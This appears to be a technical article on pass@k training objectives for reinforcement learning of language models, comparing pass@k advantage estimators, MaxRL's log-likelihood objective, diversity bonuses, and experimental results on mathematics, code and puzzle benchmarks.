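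Pass@k does not directly reward a model for producing k different solutions, although Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, expect a model trained for pass@k to do so. For a single problem, pass@k depends only on p, the probability that one attempt passes. As Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, pass@1 and pass@k can rank models differently only when averaged over several problems. Any gain in variety has to come indirectly, for example because training stops reinforcing the usual solution to a problem that the model already solves.

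### A pass@k update from eight verdicts

Since p is unknown, the trainer has to estimate the pass@k gradient from a group of attempts. For example, two of the eight attempts at the odd-numbers problem passed. If k is 4, there are 70 ways to select four of the eight attempts, and 55 of these selections contain a pass. Each attempt belongs to 35 selections.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives each attempt a credit equal to the fraction of its selections that contain at least one pass. A passing attempt gets a credit of 1, because all 35 of its selections contain a pass. A failed attempt gets 0.71, because 25 of its 35 selections do. Multiplying the credits by k/G gives an unbiased estimate of the pass@k gradient, but the estimate is noisy because training raises the probability of failed attempts nearly as much as that of successful ones.

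The experiments use a less noisy version that credits an attempt only for selections that would fail without it. Each passing program is the only pass in 20 of the 35 selections that include it, so its credit is 20/35, or about 0.57. A failed attempt never makes a selection pass, so it gets 0.

Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, object that these advantages are never negative, which leaves avoidable noise in the update. The usual remedy is to subtract the average credit of the other attempts, but that would bias the update here. Whether one attempt passes affects the credit of all the others, so the average depends on the attempt it is subtracted from. Takashiro and colleagues therefore recompute the other attempts' credits without that attempt and use their average as the baseline. In the example, this baseline is 0.14 for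 every attempt. Each pass then gets an advantage of +0.43 and each failure gets −0.14, and the eight advantages sum to zero.

Chen, Qin and colleagues reach a similar result by applying GRPO to the selections. A selection has a reward of 1 if it contains a pass and 0 otherwise. The mean reward over the 70 selections is 0.79 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so a successful selection has an advantage of +0.52 and a failed one −1.91. Each attempt's advantage is the average over the selections that contain it, which is +0.52 for a pass and −0.17 for a failure. In the first version of the method, the researchers divided the attempts into separate sets of k. In the second, they drew overlapping sets at random. The final formula covers every possible selection, which removes the randomness of the draw.

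In both centered methods, as in GRPO, the advantage of a pass in this group is three times the size of the advantage of a failure. The methods differ in how the advantages change in size with the number of passes. The table gives the advantage of a pass and of a failure in groups of eight.

| Passes | GRPO | Takashiro and colleagues, k = 4 | Chen, Qin and colleagues, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65, −0.38 | +1.00, −0.14 | +1.00, −0.14 |
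| 2 | +1.73, −0.58 | +0.43, −0.14 | +0.52, −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.03, −0.03 | +0.12, −0.12 |
| 5 or more | nonzero until all pass | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In a group with five passes and three failures, every selection of four attempts includes a pass, so the group provides no signal. A pass@k objective thus removes the signal from some groups that contain both passes and failures. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that Chen, Qin and colleagues also tried blending their advantages with GRPO's, in proportions set by the group's pass rate, so that easier problems would keep some influence.

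### Results of training for pass@k

Walder and Karkhanis trained Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with 16 attempts per problem and three runs per setting. For mathematics, they trained and tested on separate parts of MATH. For code, they trained on MBPP, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward, and tested on HumanEval. They also used the easier public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few colored grids. The table compares results, in percent, from ordinary training and training for pass@8.

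| Model and test | Pass@1, ordinary | Pass@1, trained for pass@8 | Pass@16, ordinary | Pass@16, trained for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, MATH | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.1, MATH | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2, code | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1, code | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.1, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

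On mathematics and code, pass@16 rose by 5 to 11 points and pass@1 fell by 1.6 to 3.8 points. Values of k between 1 and 8 gave intermediate results on both measures, which makes the pattern more convincing than a single pair of runs would.

Differences of a point or so are still uncertain. After ordinary training, Llama's pass@2 on code was only 0.07 points above its pass@1, but its pass@4 was another 1.8 points higher. For a fixed model, each additional attempt raises pass@k by no more than the previous one, so these scores can't all come from the same model and the same set of attempts.

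On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, training for pass@8 raised both measures substantially. Gemma solved 84% of its training puzzles at least once while training for pass@8, compared with only 12% over a whole run of ordinary training. Walder and Karkhanis attribute the difference to better exploration. Groups without a pass gave the model nothing to learn from under either objective, so the advantage must have come from how training used the passes the model found.

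Chen, Qin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Enigmata, a set of logic puzzles. They report that ordinary training hardly changed pass@k, and pass@1 eventually stopped improving. Their method kept raising pass@k, while pass@1 held steady or improved. Drawing random overlapping sets from 32 attempts worked about as well as dividing 128 attempts into separate sets, and required a quarter of the sampling.

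Both teams also found that they could train a model for pass@k first and for pass@1 afterwards. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. Their final model matched an ordinarily trained model on pass@1 and exceeded it at every larger k they measured. When Chen, Qin and colleagues followed their method with ordinary training, their 7-billion-parameter model outscored GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, two leading models of the previous year or so, on the puzzles.

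To test whether centering the advantages helps, Takashiro and colleagues trained two models for pass@2 with and without their baseline. They couldn't measure the gradient's variance directly, so they estimated it from the optimizer's running averages. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this estimate was 77.4% lower with the baseline by the end of training. Average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks was 2.4% higher for that model and 5.2% higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO remained competitive at very small k.

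### Why pass@1 can fall

A pass@k update can lower pass@1 because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Suppose a small change to the model would raise p from 0.050 to 0.054 on a hard problem and lower it from 0.50 to 0.49 on an easier one. Average pass@1 over the two problems would fall by 0.3 points. Pass@8 would rise by 2.2 points on the hard problem and fall by less than 0.1 on the easier one, for an average rise of about 1.1 points. Training for pass@8 would therefore make this change, which is the opposite of what training for pass@1 would do.

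Barakat and colleagues turn this into a general condition. They measure each problem's agreement with the overall goal by the inner product of its own gradient ∇p and the gradient of average pass@1. The agreement is negative if improving that problem would lower the average. A small pass@k step then lowers pass@1 when

average of k(1 − p)^(k − 1) · agreement < 0

With every weight equal to 1, this average is the squared length of the pass@1 gradient, which can't be negative. The pass@k weights can make it negative if the problems with low success probabilities also conflict with the rest. If the hard problems reward methods that help with the easier ones, the same weights can raise both pass@1 and pass@k, as happened on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The researchers also prove that, under some conditions on the difficulty of the conflicting problems, a larger k makes a conflict between pass@1 and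 pass@k more likely.

### Maximizing the log-probability of success

A trainer who optimizes pass@k has to choose k. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the choice by maximizing log p, the quantity that supervised learning maximizes for a correct label. The logarithm has the expansion

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Each power (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail, which equals 1 − pass@k. The gradient of log p is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary RLVR uses only the first term, the gradient of pass@1.

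The estimator for this sum is simpler than the ones for pass@k. In a large group, the mean score vector of the passing attempts is ∇p / p, which is the gradient of log p. The trainer can therefore add the score vectors of the passes and divide by the number of passes, whereas plain REINFORCE divides by the number of attempts. If nothing passes, the update is zero. Tajwar and colleagues prove that with G attempts, the average of this estimate equals the sum of the first G terms.

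Their method, MaxRL, also subtracts the group's mean reward, which gives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group mean

In MaxRL, a pass in a group of eight attempts gets +7 if it is the only pass, +3 if there are two passes, +1 if there are four and +0.14 if there are seven. A failure gets −1 in any group that has both passes and failures. Skipping groups without a pass removes one term from the sum, so the weight on a problem is (1 − (1 − p)^(G − 1)) / p, where G is the group size. At p = 0.05, this weight is 6.0 with groups of eight, 10.7 with 16 and 19.2 with 64, compared with 20 for log p itself. A larger group therefore moves the MaxRL objective closer to log p as well as making the estimate less noisy, which is the only effect of a larger group in ordinary training.

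Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where a trainer can compute log p exactly. With enough attempts per image, MaxRL closely followed training on the exact log p, while REINFORCE made little progress because the classifier was rarely right at the start. They then trained a model with 3 million parameters to find paths through a million mazes. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze outperformed RLOO with 128 attempts at every k they tested, and MaxRL with 16 outperformed GRPO with 128.

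A 360-million-parameter language model trained on GSM8K for 50 epochs improved more slowly at first with MaxRL than with RLOO or GRPO. RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, and MaxRL overtook them after about 30. MaxRL also kept pass@k above the base model's for much of the run, whereas pass@k fell sharply with the other two methods.

In the largest experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. They tested the models on four benchmarks. MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO on pass@1. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, it had a higher pass@k at large k than both GRPO and the base model. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts to reach the same pass@k.

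These results suggest that a trainer can improve pass@k without giving up pass@1, possibly because log-likelihood still gives a problem the model solves half the time a weight of 2, while pass@8 gives it 0.06. The conflict that Barakat and colleagues describe could still arise under log-likelihood, because it also favors hard problems, with ten times as much weight at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.5.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to graded rewards by treating every possible reward threshold as a separate pass/fail criterion. When a model was trained this way to speed up programs, the best of its 1,024 attempts ran on average 7.7 times as fast as the original program. A model trained with GRPO learned to copy the original, and its best attempt ran on average 0.98 times as fast. However, a larger share of the new method's attempts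 failed the tests than of GRPO's.

### From advantages to objectives and back

MaxRL starts from an objective and derives the advantages, whereas Chen, Qin and colleagues designed the advantages directly. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show how to translate between the two. Suppose a trainer wants to maximize some function F(p), averaged over problems. The slope of F(p) is F′(p) · ∇p, so if p̂ is the group's pass rate, a suitable advantage is

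Aᵢ = F′(p̂) · (rᵢ − p̂)

With F(p) = p, the formula gives the advantage in Dr. GRPO. With F(p) = log p, F′(p̂) = 1/p̂, and the formula gives MaxRL's advantage. Conversely, if a method multiplies s̄₊ − s̄₋ by a factor ω(p̂), its objective for large groups is the function whose slope is ω(p) / (p(1 − p)).

This calculation gives (2/k) · arcsin(√pass@k) for the advantages Chen, Qin and colleagues used, which is GRPO's arcsine transformation applied to pass@k. The transformed objective favors hard problems much less strongly than pass@k itself. For k = 8, it gives a problem at p = 0.05 about 12 times the weight of one at p = 0.5, compared with 89 times for pass@8. This may be one reason why Chen, Qin and colleagues' training didn't reduce pass@1 while Walder and Karkhanis's did, though the two studies also used different models and problems.

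Some trainers use an informal adjustment to favor hard problems, multiplying GRPO's advantages by the share of attempts that failed. The same approach shows that the objective then becomes arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)), up to a constant factor. The second term is the standard deviation of the reward, which is largest when the model solves the problem half the time. This term reduces the incentive to make an already reliable solution more reliable.

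The translation is exact only for very large groups. In a small group, p̂ is a rough estimate of p, and a curved function of it, such as 1/p̂, is wrong on average. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that GRPO has the same bias and works well anyway. They also derive unbiased versions for pass@k, which require separate correction factors for passes and failures.

### Diversity bonuses

A trainer can also reward variety directly, most commonly with an entropy bonus. But the bonus encourages varied mistakes as much as varied solutions, and the trainer has to tune its strength.

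Walder and Karkhanis compared their method with an entropy bonus, trying several bonus strengths for each model and task and reporting only the best. For Gemma 2 on code, the bonus raised pass@16 from 61.0% to 65.3%, while their method, training for pass@8, raised it to 71.9%. Both lowered pass@1 by about two points. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, Gemma's pass@16 was 8.2% with ordinary training, 8.9% with the bonus, and 44.5% with training for pass@8.

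Other bonuses depend on whether the attempt passes. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) give a correct attempt a small extra reward if it is unusually long or short for its group, because they assume that solutions of different lengths often use different reasoning. They give this bonus only on problems where the model's attempts mostly agree, and combine it with the pass@k advantages of Chen, Qin and colleagues. With the bonus, two passing attempts at the same problem can receive different rewards, which pass@k alone does not allow.

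### When pass@k is worth optimizing

None of these objectives lets a model learn from a group without a pass. They give a rare pass more weight, but the average weight in MaxRL can't exceed G − 1 for groups of G attempts. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, groups of eight give a weight of about 7, while maximizing log p would require 1,000. The model still needs larger groups, hints or partial credit to learn from problems that it almost never solves.

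Extra weight on rare passes also magnifies the effect of the checker's mistakes. Suppose the only pass in a group of eight is a wrong program that a weak test suite accepted. GRPO gives that program 2.65 times the advantage of a pass in an evenly split group. The factor is 7 for MaxRL and about 8 for the method of Chen, Qin and colleagues with k = 4.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested pass@k advantages with very unreliable verdicts. They trained models on mathematics problems without known answers, treating the most common answer in each group as correct. That answer was often wrong on problems where the attempts disagreed, and pass@k training emphasizes those problems. Pass@k fell during training, though less than with ordinary advantages. When the researchers used the true answers, the same advantages kept the responses varied. This is an extreme case, because a test suite makes far fewer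 errors than a majority vote among attempts that disagree, but it shows that a trainer should check the verdicts on hard problems before giving those problems more weight.

A higher pass@k also helps only if someone can pick out the correct attempt. The savings that Tajwar and colleagues report assume a perfect checker at the time of use. Programmers with a good test suite and mathematicians with a proof checker come close to having one, and they benefit most if the k used in training is near the number of attempts they can make. In Walder and Karkhanis's experiments, the best score for a given number of attempts usually came from the nearest k. Barakat and colleagues list common situations in which pass@1 matters more, including tight limits on time or cost and questions that no program can check. With 16 attempts, the version of Llama-3.1 trained for pass@8 solves 79.3% of the programming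 problems and the ordinary version solves 72.8%, so a user with tests and time for 16 attempts would prefer the first. The ordinary version is still better for someone who takes the first program without testing it, because that program is correct 67.4% of the time instead of 63.6%.
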